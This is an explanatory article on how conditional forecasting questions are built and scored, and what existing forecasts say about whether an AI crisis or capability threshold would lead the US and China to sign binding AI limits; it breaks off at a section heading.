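# Conditional forecasts of whether an AI crisis or capability milestone would lead states to sign binding limits

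## What a conditional question about AI crises and treaties asks

A conditional forecast estimates how likely one event is if another happens. In AI policy, such forecasts help examine the common hunch that governments will not accept real limits on artificial intelligence until something goes badly wrong, and may then accept them quickly. A disaster might instead lead governments to blame one another, or change nothing. Forecasters can quantify this disagreement by estimating the chance of a treaty twice, once assuming a serious AI crisis and once assuming none.

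The simpler tool is the *unconditional question*, which asks for the chance of a treaty whatever else happens. Whether the conditional form reveals more about crisis-driven cooperation than the unconditional form is a matter of dispute, and the answer depends a good deal on how the questions work in detail. Here is a model question:

> If an AI system causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before 2029, will the United States and China both sign a legally binding agreement that caps AI training or deployment?

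### The parts of the question

The *trigger* is the event in the "if" clause, here a certain amount of harm from an AI system. The *outcome* is the event whose probability forecasters estimate, here the signing of *binding limits*, meaning commitments in international law that restrict AI development or use. The question names the states that have to sign, so the answer would still be No if forty other countries signed a treaty, or if the United States signed one without China. The question sets a deadline for the trigger (the end of 2028) but not for the outcome, and choosing one is more difficult than it seems.

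The single-sentence question comes with *resolution criteria*, the written rules for deciding, perhaps years later, whether the trigger and the outcome occurred. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, compares these rules to a legal contract. If two careful readers interpret them in different but reasonable ways, one will get a bad score through no fault of their own, and the forecasts will carry little information because people were answering different questions.

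The model question does not specify whether an AI system "causes" a death when a person follows its instructions for making a poison, whether the 50 deaths must come from one event or can accumulate over a year of faulty medical advice, or whether "damage" includes falling share prices. Stocks can lose more than $100 billion of paper value in an afternoon, so failing to exclude such losses sets a much lower threshold than intended. The question also needs a rule for what counts as "caps". A treaty that kept AI out of nuclear command would restrict one use of AI, which might be read loosely as a cap on deployment. The stricter reading requires a ceiling on training or deployment in general, and it fits the wording better.

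### Incidents and capability thresholds

The trigger in the model question is an incident, but it could also be a *capability threshold*, a stated level of AI ability such as a test score or a danger level that a developer defines in its safety policy. The "if" clause could then read "if a leading developer announces before 2029 that one of its models has reached the highest danger level in its safety policy."

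If the trigger is an incident, people may dispute what caused it. Capability triggers are open to disputes about measurement because the developer usually defines the level, runs the tests and announces the result, and it can redefine the level later. Tying the trigger to a public announcement makes the question easy to resolve, but a model that had the capability would not count if its developer didn't announce it.

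A crisis and a capability milestone would also lead to a treaty by different political routes. Fifty deaths make the news everywhere, but a capability level may mean nothing to anyone outside the field, or may alarm a defence ministry without concerning the public. People who write these questions usually have in mind a *warning shot*, an event short of global catastrophe that makes a larger future danger plain to governments or the public. Because people wouldn't agree on whether a warning shot had occurred, question writers use resolution criteria that anyone can count, such as deaths. These criteria are a loose substitute, since fifty deaths from faulty drug-dosing software might pass as an ordinary product-safety scandal.

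The "if" clause of the model question covers everything from that dosing scandal to an attack that kills thousands. A forecast for the crisis branch is an average over all of these events, weighted by how likely each one is. Small disasters are generally more common than large ones, so events that barely qualify probably get much of the weight.

### Conditional pairs

Write C for the crisis and T for the treaty. The conditional probability of a treaty given a crisis is

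P(T | C) = P(T and C) / P(C).

Counting imaginary futures makes this easier to see. Take 1,000 of them, with invented numbers. A crisis happens in 100, and the two governments sign a treaty in 10 of those. In the other 900 there is no crisis, and they sign in 18. The chance of a treaty is then 10% given a crisis and 2% given none. The unconditional chance is 28 in 1,000, or 2.8%, which is the average of the two conditional chances weighted by how likely each branch is:

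P(T) = P(C) × P(T | C) + P(not C) × P(T | not C) = 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.028.

A *conditional pair* is two forecasts of the same outcome, one for each branch. The *conditional gap* is the difference between them, which is 8 percentage points in this case. Different pairs can produce the same unconditional forecast. For example, two forecasters might both put the chance of a crisis at 10%. One thinks that only a crisis could produce a treaty, and forecasts 28% with a crisis and 0% without one. The other thinks that a crisis makes no difference, and forecasts 2.8% either way. Both forecasts come to 2.8% overall, so an unconditional question would not reveal the disagreement.

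Metaculus built a question type around this idea. Its *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) calls the "if" event the Parent question and the outcome the Child question. In one launch example, users gave Alphabet, Google's owner, a 56% chance of falling below $1 trillion in market value if Microsoft's search engine, Bing, reached a 5% market share, and a 44% chance if Bing did not. Metaculus advised question writers to look for interesting relationships, in which either the Parent might cause the Child or one factor, a *common cause*, might drive both. Because a common cause can also produce a gap between the two forecasts, the gap alone does not show how much the Parent affects the Child. Metaculus later ran a tournament of conditional pairs, the *Conditional Cup* (2023), with one new pair a week and about 60 planned over 14 months.

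### Scoring, annulment and refunds

Only one branch of a conditional pair can come true, so Metaculus *annuls* the other, canceling its forecasts without scoring them. In Metaculus's example, the Parent is rain today and the Child is rain tomorrow. If it rains today but not tomorrow, the platform annuls the "if No" forecast, resolves the "if Yes" forecast as No, and scores it like any ordinary yes-or-no question. Metaculus has a separate "Ambiguous" resolution for cases where nobody can establish what happened. A question about an AI crisis could easily resolve that way if investigators were still arguing over whether the software or its operators killed people.

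Metaculus scores forecasts with a logarithmic rule, described in its *Scores FAQ*. A forecaster's log score is ln(p), where p is the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. The rule is *proper*, meaning that forecasters get the best score on average by reporting what they believe. The Baseline score rescales the log score so that, on a yes-or-no question, a forecast of 50% earns 0 and complete certainty in the right answer earns 100. Its formula is 100 × (1 + log₂ p). Someone who believes an event has an 80% chance can expect about 28 points for forecasting 80% and about 21 for exaggerating to 90%.

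Treaties after a crisis may well be improbable, and at low probabilities the log score is lopsided. Lowering a forecast from 1% to 0.1% improves the score by only 0.009 if no treaty comes, but worsens it by 2.3 if one does. This gives forecasters a reason to distinguish "very unlikely" from "almost impossible", though it takes many questions, or a surprise, before that care shows in their track records.

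A forecaster who answered the model question with the invented figures above, 10% if there is a crisis and 2% if there isn't, would get one of these four results.

| | Both states sign | They do not both sign |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis | The 10% forecast scores −232 | The 10% forecast scores +85 |
| No crisis | The 2% forecast scores −464 | The 2% forecast scores +97 |

These are scores at a single moment. Metaculus averages them over the whole life of a question, and when a question resolves early, it scores the remaining time as zero. Without that rule, forecasters could game a treaty question, because it can resolve Yes on any day but No only at the deadline. They could forecast close to 100% at the start, get a high score if the signing came early, and lower their forecast later if it didn't.

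Forecasters still have an incentive to answer honestly when a question can be annulled. Their expected score on the crisis branch is the ordinary expected score multiplied by P(C), and multiplying by a constant does not change which answer is best.

Prediction markets, where people buy and sell shares in an outcome, get the same effect through refunds. Suppose that a share pays $1 if a treaty follows a crisis and nothing if a crisis passes without one. If no crisis happens, the operator calls off the trades and returns the purchase price. A trader who buys at price q expects a profit of

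P(C) × [P(T | C) − q],

which is zero exactly when q equals P(T | C). That is why observers can read the price as a conditional probability. The factor P(C) also shrinks the expected profit when a crisis is unlikely, which is a reason for bettors to stay away.

### Signed, ratified, in force, binding

The outcome in the model question depends on the words "sign" and "legally binding", which lawyers use more narrowly than newspapers do. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". A document's name therefore doesn't determine whether it is a treaty. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* classes the 1984 Joint Declaration between the United Kingdom and China on Hong Kong as a treaty, but describes the 1992 Rio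 Declaration as a statement of aspirations.

Whether a text is binding depends on whether the parties meant to create legal duties. If they did not, the text is a *political commitment*, which governments may well keep but can abandon without breaking a treaty. When the parties' intention is unclear, the Institute of International Law (1983) looks for it in the terms they used, the circumstances in which they adopted the text, and their behaviour afterwards. Later behaviour is hard for a forecasting platform to use, because it has to resolve the question on a set date and cannot wait to see how two governments behave. Lawyers are still working on the distinction, and a special rapporteur at the International Law Commission, a United Nations body, has been studying how to tell treaties from non-binding agreements.

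Signing a treaty can mean two things. A *definitive signature* binds the state at once, and governments use it mostly for routine two-party agreements. They usually sign more important treaties *subject to ratification*. That kind of signature fixes the text and shows that the state is willing to proceed, but it does not yet express consent to be bound. The state must still refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it will not join.

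*Ratification* is the later act by which a state consents internationally to be bound, after any approval its constitution requires. *Entry into force* is when the treaty starts to bind its parties. The treaty itself normally sets the conditions for this, often a minimum number of ratifications.

So the model question could resolve Yes on the day of a signing ceremony, before either Washington or Beijing had any duty to cap anything. A question about ratification would set a higher bar, and one about entry into force could set a higher bar still. But signature comes first, which is an advantage when the window is short. The wording could also miss some binding commitments. A state can join a treaty by *accession*, without having signed it, and be just as bound as the signatories. Two states can also bind themselves by exchanging letters, each signed by only one side. Resolution criteria that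 say "sign or otherwise consent to be bound" would cover these cases.

### A binding AI treaty that caps nothing

One AI treaty already exists, the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). The Council is a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union. Wahl, in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, calls the convention the first legally binding international instrument on AI.

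The convention's duties are real but general. Parties must maintain measures for transparency, accountability, privacy and risk management. Article 3 excludes national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exemption covers most of what people mean by "AI training". Article 16(4) comes closest to a cap. It requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on certain uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but a party that does the assessment and finds no need has still complied.

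The convention also shows that ratification can come long after signature. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 20 states and the European Union as signatories. The United States and the United Kingdom signed on the first day. Only the EU has ratified, on 15 May 2026, twenty months after it signed, as the Council of Europe (2026) also announced. Ratification required a vote in the European Parliament, which passed by 455 to 101 with 74 abstentions, according to Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*. The convention is not yet in force because it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three.

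China has not signed the convention and was not eligible to. Only Council of Europe member states, the EU and the non-member states that helped draft the text can sign, and Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first ever international legally binding* does not list China among the drafters. China could accede after the convention enters into force, but only if it is invited and all the parties consent.

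The model question includes a clause about caps to exclude agreements that don't restrict any developer's training runs. The United States signed such an agreement in 2024, and it would have met the country's half of the condition if the question had asked only for "a legally binding agreement on AI".

### Why the window is hard to set

The model question still has no deadline for the signatures. "Within three years of the event" works well only on the crisis branch, where it allows the same amount of time for a treaty after any crisis. The other branch has no event to count from. If the Child question said "within three years of such an incident", it would automatically resolve No whenever no incident occurred, and the wording would create the conditional gap.

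A writer could give the quiet branch an artificial starting date, say 1 January 2029, but the two branches would then cover different periods. If a crisis occurred in early 2027, its three-year window would end in early 2030, while the quiet branch would run from 2029 to the end of 2031, entirely after the next American presidential election. Part of any gap between the two forecasts would come from the difference in dates. Metaculus' format is also poorly suited to this fix, because the Parent and the Child must already exist as separate yes-or-no questions.

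That leaves a fixed calendar deadline. The crudest version sets the same deadline, the end of 2028, for both the trigger and the outcome. If a crisis happened in November 2028, two rival powers would have only a few weeks to sign a treaty. It would almost certainly be counted as a crisis without a treaty, even if both governments signed one in 2030. If a crisis is equally likely in every month from October 2026 to December 2028, the average time left after it is a little over a year. Forecasters who notice this will lower their probability of a treaty after a crisis, and a reader could mistake the low number for pessimism about governments.

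It is better to set a later deadline for the outcome than for the trigger. For example, one of the sample pairs that Metaculus published asks whether the United States will go to war with China by 2035 if Chinese GDP overtakes American GDP by 2030. In the model question, the deadline would be the end of 2028 for the trigger and the end of 2031 for the signatures. States would then have at least three years to sign after any crisis, and up to five after an early one.

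This also creates problems. The two governments might sign in 2027 and the crisis might come in 2028, so the crisis branch would resolve Yes for a treaty the crisis did not cause. Counting only signatures that come after the trigger would fix that, but it would bring back the problem of the missing starting date. The opposite error is harder to see. If a disaster in 2030 frightens both governments into signing in 2031, their treaty counts as one without a crisis, because the disaster came too late for the trigger. The longer the stagger, the more of these treaties the no-crisis branch includes, and the smaller the conditional gap looks.

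Another option is to ask when states would sign instead of whether they would sign by a fixed date. *Metaculus Introduces Conditional Continuous Questions* describes pairs in which the Parent is still a yes-or-no event but the Child can take a range of values. If the Child were the date of signature, forecasters would give a probability distribution over dates for each branch, and readers could then choose their own cut-off, such as 2029 or 2032. The 2030 disaster would still be counted in the wrong branch because it comes after the Parent's deadline.

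## The forecasts made so far

Nobody appears to have published a forecast on the exact model question, which asks whether the United States and China would both sign a cap if a serious AI crisis occurred. Existing forecasts cover only part of it, more often the treaty than the crisis.

### The 2023 workshop

The earliest of these forecasts come from a two-day workshop Metaculus held in spring 2023 with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had just published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on leading AI development. About 20 people took part, some of them Metaculus "Pro Forecasters" and the rest specialists in AI or AI policy. They started from four scenarios for 2030, listed developments that might make each one more likely, and then forecast how governments and companies would respond. Many of their questions were conditional, such as how likely a policy would be if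 a warning shot occurred.

The result closest to the model question concerns *compute*, the computing power that developers use to train AI systems. The median forecast was a 30% chance that the United States would restrict compute by 2025 if a "moderate catastrophe" happened first, compared with 10% otherwise. Participants repeatedly argued that a warning shot could win support for proposals that were then too radical for mainstream politics.

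The trigger was a "moderate catastrophe", meaning a disaster, or a series of disasters within 30 days, that drew a public statement of concern from a senior official of one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France). Heads of state, cabinet members, foreign ministers and national security advisers all counted. The definition set no minimum amount of harm, so a statement from one minister would have been enough if people agreed that the event was a disaster. This helps to explain why participants gave such an event an 80% chance by 2030, but gave only a 2% chance to an AI catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity.

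Defining a crisis by the official reaction to it also raises the conditional forecast. A disaster that no senior official mentions doesn't count, so the condition already includes the first step of a political response. Restrictions should be more likely after a crisis defined this way than after one that qualifies by its death toll alone. The model question defines a crisis by deaths and dollars, so its crisis branch would include disasters that governments ignored.

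On average, only five or six people answered each question, and with five answers the median is the middle person's forecast. Metaculus warned that the forecasts had "low to moderate resilience".

The numbers also fit together a little awkwardly. Participants gave compute restrictions a 15% chance by 2027, with no condition attached. If p is the chance of a moderate catastrophe before 2025, then their two conditional forecasts imply that the chance of restrictions by 2025 was

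0.30p + 0.10(1 − p) = 0.10 + 0.20p.

This shouldn't be more than 15%, because a restriction that arrived by 2025 also arrived by 2027. So p could be at most 25%. But if the 80% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 built up at a steady rate from the time of the workshop, p would be about 33%. The mismatch is small, and it disappears if participants expected the danger to grow over time. It may also have arisen because different small groups of people answered different questions.

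The deadline has now passed. Metaculus resolved a separate question, whether the United States would restrict compute before 2026, as No. Both of the workshop's conditional forecasts were well under 50%, so a No is unsurprising whether or not anything before 2025 counted as a moderate catastrophe. It is also weak evidence on whether the 20-point gap was right.

The workshop participants gave a 16% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty by 2030 requiring mutual transparency about large training runs. This forecast was not conditional on a crisis. The model question also concerns a treaty between these two states, but one that sets limits rather than requiring them to share information. A treaty that capped training would presumably be harder to agree on, so 16% is probably too high for the model question's outcome over the same period.

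Participants linked a crisis to a treaty only in a story illustrating one of the four scenarios, and they gave no probability for any of its events. In the story, terrorists in 2026 use a language model to blackmail politicians in several countries, including the United States and China. Resignations, suicides and an assassination follow. The publicity pushes governments towards a pause, and the United States leads the way to a treaty banning training runs above about 10²⁸ floating-point operations, the usual measure of how much computation a run takes. China resists at first, then complies because its access to AI chips depends on taking part. The story also places China at least five years behind in AI, which makes the bargain much easier to imagine.

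### A TikTok ban and a million deaths

For one pair of questions in Metaculus's Conditional Cup, eleven people forecast the chance of a US-China AI treaty with and without an American ban or forced sale of TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. They gave a treaty a 1% chance with a ban or sale and 5% without. The TikTok condition resolved Yes and the treaty question resolved No, so Metaculus scored the 1% forecast and annulled the other.

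The outcome here is close to the model question's, but the trigger is nothing like an AI crisis. A TikTok ban is mainly a sign of how bad relations between the US and China are, and bad relations make both a ban and a failure to agree on AI more likely. The negative gap is therefore not evidence against a crisis helping. Timing may also explain part of the gap. Once the TikTok question had resolved, forecasters had no reason to keep updating the "if No" forecast, while the live forecast could keep falling as the treaty deadline approached.

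The resolution also provided little information. Scored at a single moment, a 1% forecast earns about 98.6 Baseline points when no treaty comes, and a 5% forecast earns about 92.6. Forecasters who saw no difference between the branches and entered 5% on both would have scored only about six points lower than with a 1% forecast.

Another Metaculus question, *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024), has a relevant trigger on a far larger scale and asks whether the policy response would be insufficient. It resembles the question that ranked as most informative about extinction risk in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* study. The estimated chance of an insufficient response rose from 69% in December 2024, with 22 forecasters, to 78% by August 2025, with 34, according to *Forecasting AI Futures*, a Metaculus page that collects questions on the subject.

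The forecasters behind this answer thought governments would probably fall short even after a million deaths, whereas the workshop participants associated a minister's statement of concern with a tripled chance of compute limits. These views are compatible, because a response can be much stronger than before and still be inadequate. A treaty signed after the million deaths could cap training too loosely to matter, and the model question would then resolve Yes even though many people would call the response insufficient. The remaining 22% is therefore not the chance of a treaty.

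The million-deaths question also has only one branch, because there is no response to judge if the deaths never happen. It therefore cannot have a conditional gap, and it gives no forecast of how governments would act without those deaths. The forecasters will get a score for it only if AI kills a million people, so they will probably never get one.

Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, have made the policy response the condition instead of the outcome. In *Conditional on the following events*, the price implied a 66% chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 if an AI catastrophe met with an insufficient response, and a 4% chance if it met with a sufficient one. Hardly anyone had traded, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The forecasts estimate how much a sufficient response would reduce the risk, but not how likely such a response is.

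### Treaty forecasts with no condition

Unconditional treaty questions are easier to find. In June 2026, for example, 144 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 9% chance that the United States and China would agree to limit the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) before 2029.

Two older series have smaller followings. Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) covers any treaty that "controls or monitors AI development", while Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* requires only that both countries sign such a treaty. On Manifold, people have traded on whether the US and China will agree to restrict frontier research before 2027, and Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* runs to the end of 2033. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly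 AI that can do most mental work as well as people can.

| Outcome | Platform | Date of forecast | Chance | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and China agree to limit frontier AI development | Metaculus | June 2026 | 9% before 2029 | 144 |
| US and China both party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | Metaculus | October 2025 | 16% by 2030, 25% by 2035 | 22 |
| US and China both sign such a treaty | Metaculus | August to October 2025 | 26% by 2030, 40% by 2035, 50% by 2040 | 26 |
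| US and China sign an agreement restricting frontier AI research because of extinction risk | Manifold | 10 March 2026 | 6% before 2027 | |
| International moratorium on frontier AGI development | Manifold | March 2026 | 23% by the end of 2033 | |

The first row is the closest match to the model question. It names the same two states and is about limits, so a treaty that only sets up monitoring would not count. But its title refers to reaching an agreement, which is weaker than signing a legally binding one, and it ends three years before the model question's deadline for signatures. The looser outcome raises the probability and the shorter window lowers it, and it is hard to say which matters more.

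The 9% and the 26% in the third row are far apart, although their deadlines differ by only about a year. Some of the gap must come from the third row's wider outcome, which would include a treaty that let inspectors monitor training runs without capping them. The rest could come from the later date of the 9% forecast, or from the difference between a group of 144 and a group of 26. Of the two forecasts, the 9% would be the better starting point for the model question.

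Becoming party to a treaty means being bound by it, which is harder than signing it, so the second and third rows are in the right order. Taken at face value, 16% and 26% imply that if both governments sign by 2030, there is about a 60% chance that both are bound by then. That looks high given how slowly the Council of Europe's convention has moved from signature to ratification. The forecasters may have been thinking of an agreement that takes effect quickly, or the two small groups may have had different members.

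Both series fell during 2025. In January, 19 Metaculus forecasters gave a median chance of 35% that both countries would sign by 2030, 59% by 2035 and 71% by 2040. By the autumn, those figures had fallen to 26%, 40% and 50%. The "party to" series moved less, from 19% for 2030 in July to 16% in October. Politics may have made forecasters more pessimistic about a treaty, but seven new forecasters had also joined the original 19 on the signing question, and they could have lowered the median substantially even if no one else changed their forecast.

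The Manifold prices are noisier still. Manifold traders put the chance of the US-China agreement before 2027 at 9% on 7 March 2026 and at 6% three days later. An AI system manages that market, adding options and clarifying how they resolve when users ask. The much larger Metaculus group also gave 9% in June, but for a deadline two years later. Small probabilities often stay too high on markets of this kind, because someone who bets against an event priced at 6% ties up 94 units of play money to win 6.

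The moratorium question has the highest Manifold figure and unusually careful rules. For a moratorium to count, governments must halt frontier training above a set threshold, or limit compute or capabilities strictly enough to prevent AGI. They must also have real means of enforcement, such as chip controls or inspections. A ban on autonomous weapons alone would not count. These substantive requirements are more demanding than those of the model question, which any cap on training or deployment would satisfy.

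The moratorium question is looser about the form of the agreement. A coordinated set of national policies would count, even without a treaty. The participants must either include at least the United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom, or form a smaller coalition that commits to imposing the halt on everyone else. That coalition would use sanctions or export controls backed by credible threats of escalation, which may include cyber or military action. The market could therefore resolve Yes with China as the target of the agreement. A trader who expects a frightened United States to coerce its rivals and one who expects it to make a deal with them would both buy Yes, so the 23% covers both outcomes.

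Another market, Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?*, gave 17% in September 2025 to an effective international moratorium, behind an "AI winter", or long slump in progress, at 33% and benign superintelligence at 27%. The probabilities are conditional on survival, and the market's premise is that continued AI development leads to catastrophe by default. They therefore show how people who accept that premise, or are willing to bet as if they did, rank the possible explanations for survival.

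### What experts said in 2026

The best recent evidence on the trigger comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The panel includes AI experts and *superforecasters*, generalists selected for their record of accurate forecasts. The institute also surveyed members of the public.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) used the same harm threshold in its survey as the model question, an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave such an event a 62% chance by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

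The model question requires a crisis before 2029, so the earlier dates matter more. The institute says that if such an event happens at all, both experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that it would happen by 2035. Both groups also gave a 25% chance of an event by 2031. The institute doesn't make clear whether this second figure also assumes that an event happens at some point, but it probably does. The institute reports another date forecast in the same survey as the years for 25%, 50% and 75%, so 2031 and 2035 look like the first two points of the same forecast.

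On that reading, the chance of an event by 2031 is about 16% for experts (0.62 × 0.25) and about 18% for superforecasters (0.70 × 0.25), though multiplying medians gives only an approximation. If the one-in-four figure is unconditional, the chance is 25%. Either way, the experts thought a crisis large enough for the model question would probably not happen by 2031, and was even less likely by 2029.

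Small changes to the trigger can change this number a lot. In January 2025, 135 Metaculus forecasters gave a 75% chance to *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, which requires at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The death threshold is higher than LEAP's, which should make the event less likely, but the damage threshold is a hundred times lower, which presumably accounts for most of the extra probability. A software failure that grounds flights for a few days could cost $1 billion without hurting anyone, and it is hard to picture that leading two governments to negotiate.

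The LEAP forecast and the 9% treaty forecast are both unconditional, and combining them barely narrows the range of possible values for the chance of a treaty given a crisis. Suppose that a crisis before 2029 has a 10% chance, which is a guess in line with LEAP, and that the 9% applies to the model question's treaty. The chance of both a crisis and a treaty then can't exceed 9%, so the chance of a treaty given a crisis could be anywhere from zero to 0.09/0.10, or 90%.

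One more number, the ratio between the chances of a treaty with and without a crisis, would be enough to calculate both. If a crisis triples the chance of a treaty, as participants in the 2023 workshop thought it would triple the chance of American compute limits, the chance is 22.5% with a crisis and 7.5% without. But there is no good reason to apply a ratio for one government's domestic policy to an agreement between two rivals. The workshop's trigger was also much milder.

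A survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, came closer to asking about a crisis and international rules together. It collected 362 responses from foreign policy experts between 30 April and 16 June 2026. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that respondents first placed the world of 2035 on a scale from fully fragmented AI governance, where each major country runs its own competing framework, to fully coherent governance, where all major countries follow common, enforced rules. On a version of the scale where 100 is fully coherent, the median answer was 29, and more than 80% of respondents were below 50.

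When these experts considered what might change those estimates, more than 70% thought that a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, and only 9% expected it to have minimal effect. That leaves at most a fifth who thought an accident would divide countries further.

But the survey asked only for the direction of an effect, and a forecast also needs its size. People who think an accident would raise the chance of a US-China treaty from 1% to 2% could answer "more coherent", and so could people who think it would raise the chance from 1% to 60%. Someone who expects no treaty might also give that answer because they think countries would start to share incident reports. The survey also listed a binding international treaty, which is the outcome to be forecast in the model question, as an event that might make governance more coherent. A similar share of respondents chose it.

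The survey also treated separately events that could happen together. More than half of respondents thought that a conflict between the United States and China would fragment governance. An AI accident could start such a conflict, for instance if an AI system launched from one country damaged the other's power grid. It is unclear how many of the 70% had that sort of accident in mind. This matters for a treaty because respondents saw a US-China agreement as the most likely route to a binding agreement among many states.

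Brandt and Segal put the finding more strongly in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, writing that more than 70% called a serious accident the most likely trigger for change. The full results don't support that wording, because they show how many respondents expected an accident to push governance in one direction, not how many ranked it above every other event.

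The council recruited respondents from its own members and a network of partner institutions, and does not claim that they represent experts in general. Of the respondents, 84% were in North America and 3% in East Asia and the Pacific, so the survey is a weak basis for judging how Beijing would react. The large majority is good evidence of what the American foreign policy world believes about crises, but weaker evidence of what would happen after one.

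### No treaty forecast for a capability threshold

All the conditional forecasts above with a real AI trigger use harm as the trigger. There seems to be no public forecast of a treaty conditional on a capability threshold. An earlier LEAP wave covered security and geopolitics and could plausibly include one, but the institute's account of the ninth wave gives only the earlier wave's topic.

LEAP's ninth wave contains forecasts of harm that are conditional on AI capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel two scenarios for 2030. In the slow-progress scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid-progress scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2050 at 1% in the slow scenario and 5% in the rapid one. The estimates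 for 2100 were 2% and 10%.

These forecasts aren't strictly a conditional pair, because the scenarios leave out everything between an assistant and a machine that outdoes the best humans. But they show that experts will give quite different answers for different levels of AI ability. Asking the same question about a treaty instead of a catastrophe would produce something close to the missing forecast. The answer isn't obvious, because rapid progress might frighten governments into a deal or persuade each of them that stopping is too risky. In written comments, some of the panel leaned towards the first view, since they expected warning events to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe could reach that size.

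The same survey included a question about limits that governments impose on their own. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Experts put the chance at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. The forecast for a US-China agreement before 2029 was only 9%, so forecasters evidently think a government is much more likely to restrict an AI company in its own market than two rivals are to restrict each other. The outcomes also differ in scale, since blocking the release of one model would count as a restriction but would not limit any other training run.

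This question had no condition, but forecasters still brought up capability thresholds in their reasoning. Those who expected an early restriction pointed to the AI developer Anthropic's voluntary decision to withhold its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected a later one thought such voluntary restraint would replace state action. The decision moved the two groups' forecasts in opposite directions, and a pair of conditional forecasts would have shown by how much.

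On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This nearly resolved the question, but the institute did not count the order because both models were already out, so it did not restrict an initial release. A treaty question could depend on a similarly fine distinction, such as whether a cap covers only new models.

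Forecasters have also estimated the reverse, how limits would affect AI capabilities. In one pair of Metaculus questions, 12 people estimated that AI systems would be able to develop AI software in July 2028 if the United States restricted compute before 2026, and in April 2027 if it did not. No restriction came, so Metaculus annulled the July 2028 forecast. Participants in the 2023 workshop considered rules on how language models could call themselves through their own programming interfaces. They put the chance that models would improve themselves by rewriting the software around them at 90% without such rules and 67% with them. A government would want to know how much time or safety a limit would provide before signing one, but these forecasts do not cover whether reaching the milestone would lead it to sign.

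## The case for asking conditionally

The main argument for conditional questions is that an unconditional forecast can hide a disagreement, as it did for the two forecasters who both arrived at 2.8%. To see how large the disagreement can be, imagine three forecasters who all put the chance of a serious AI crisis at 25% and the chance of a US-China treaty at 16%, the figure Metaculus users gave in late 2025 for both countries being party to one by 2030. One is a believer in crisis-driven cooperation, who thinks that only a crisis could produce the treaty. A moderate thinks that a crisis would help a good deal, and a disbeliever thinks that it would make no difference. The law of total probability, which is the weighted average of the two branches used earlier, turns all three views into the same number:

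- Believer: 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.16
- Moderate: 0.25 × 0.34 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.16
- Disbeliever: 0.25 × 0.16 + 0.75 × 0.16 = 0.16

Asking them for the chance of a crisis as well doesn't help, because they agree on that too. Any pair of forecasts that satisfies

P(T | not C) = (0.16 − 0.25 × P(T | C)) / 0.75

is consistent with what they have said. Every three points added to the crisis branch take one point off the other. The crisis branch can go no higher than 64%, and it can go as low as 0%, which is what someone would say who expects a crisis to set the two governments against each other. That person would give a treaty a 21% chance without a crisis and would also report 16% overall.

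Metaculus gave the same reason for launching conditional pairs, saying they bring such differences into the open, where they can be "discussed and scored". An unconditional treaty question would give the believer, the moderate and the disbeliever the same score whatever happened. With a pair, if a treaty follows a crisis, the believer gains about 36 Baseline points on the crisis branch, the moderate loses 56 and the disbeliever loses 164. If no treaty follows the crisis, the believer loses 47, the moderate gains 40 and the disbeliever gains 75.

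The three views also call for different plans. If the believer is right, a foreign ministry should have a draft treaty ready, because the chance to sign one will come suddenly or not at all. If the disbeliever is right, it gains nothing by waiting for a disaster. (Both recommendations assume that the crisis itself would move governments, which a conditional gap does not establish.)

Writing down both branches can also expose a mistake. Someone who gives a 25% chance of a crisis, a 16% chance of a treaty overall, and a 70% chance of a treaty after a crisis has contradicted themselves, since the chance of a crisis followed by a treaty would alone be 17.5% (0.25 × 0.70). The Forecasting Research Institute built a similar check into a survey on AI risk and found that even skilled forecasters often failed it at first. People who have never thought through the branches may have the same confusion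 behind their unconditional forecasts, where nobody will notice it. So although these failures show that conditional questions are hard to answer, they are not necessarily a reason to avoid them.

### Hanson's conditional markets

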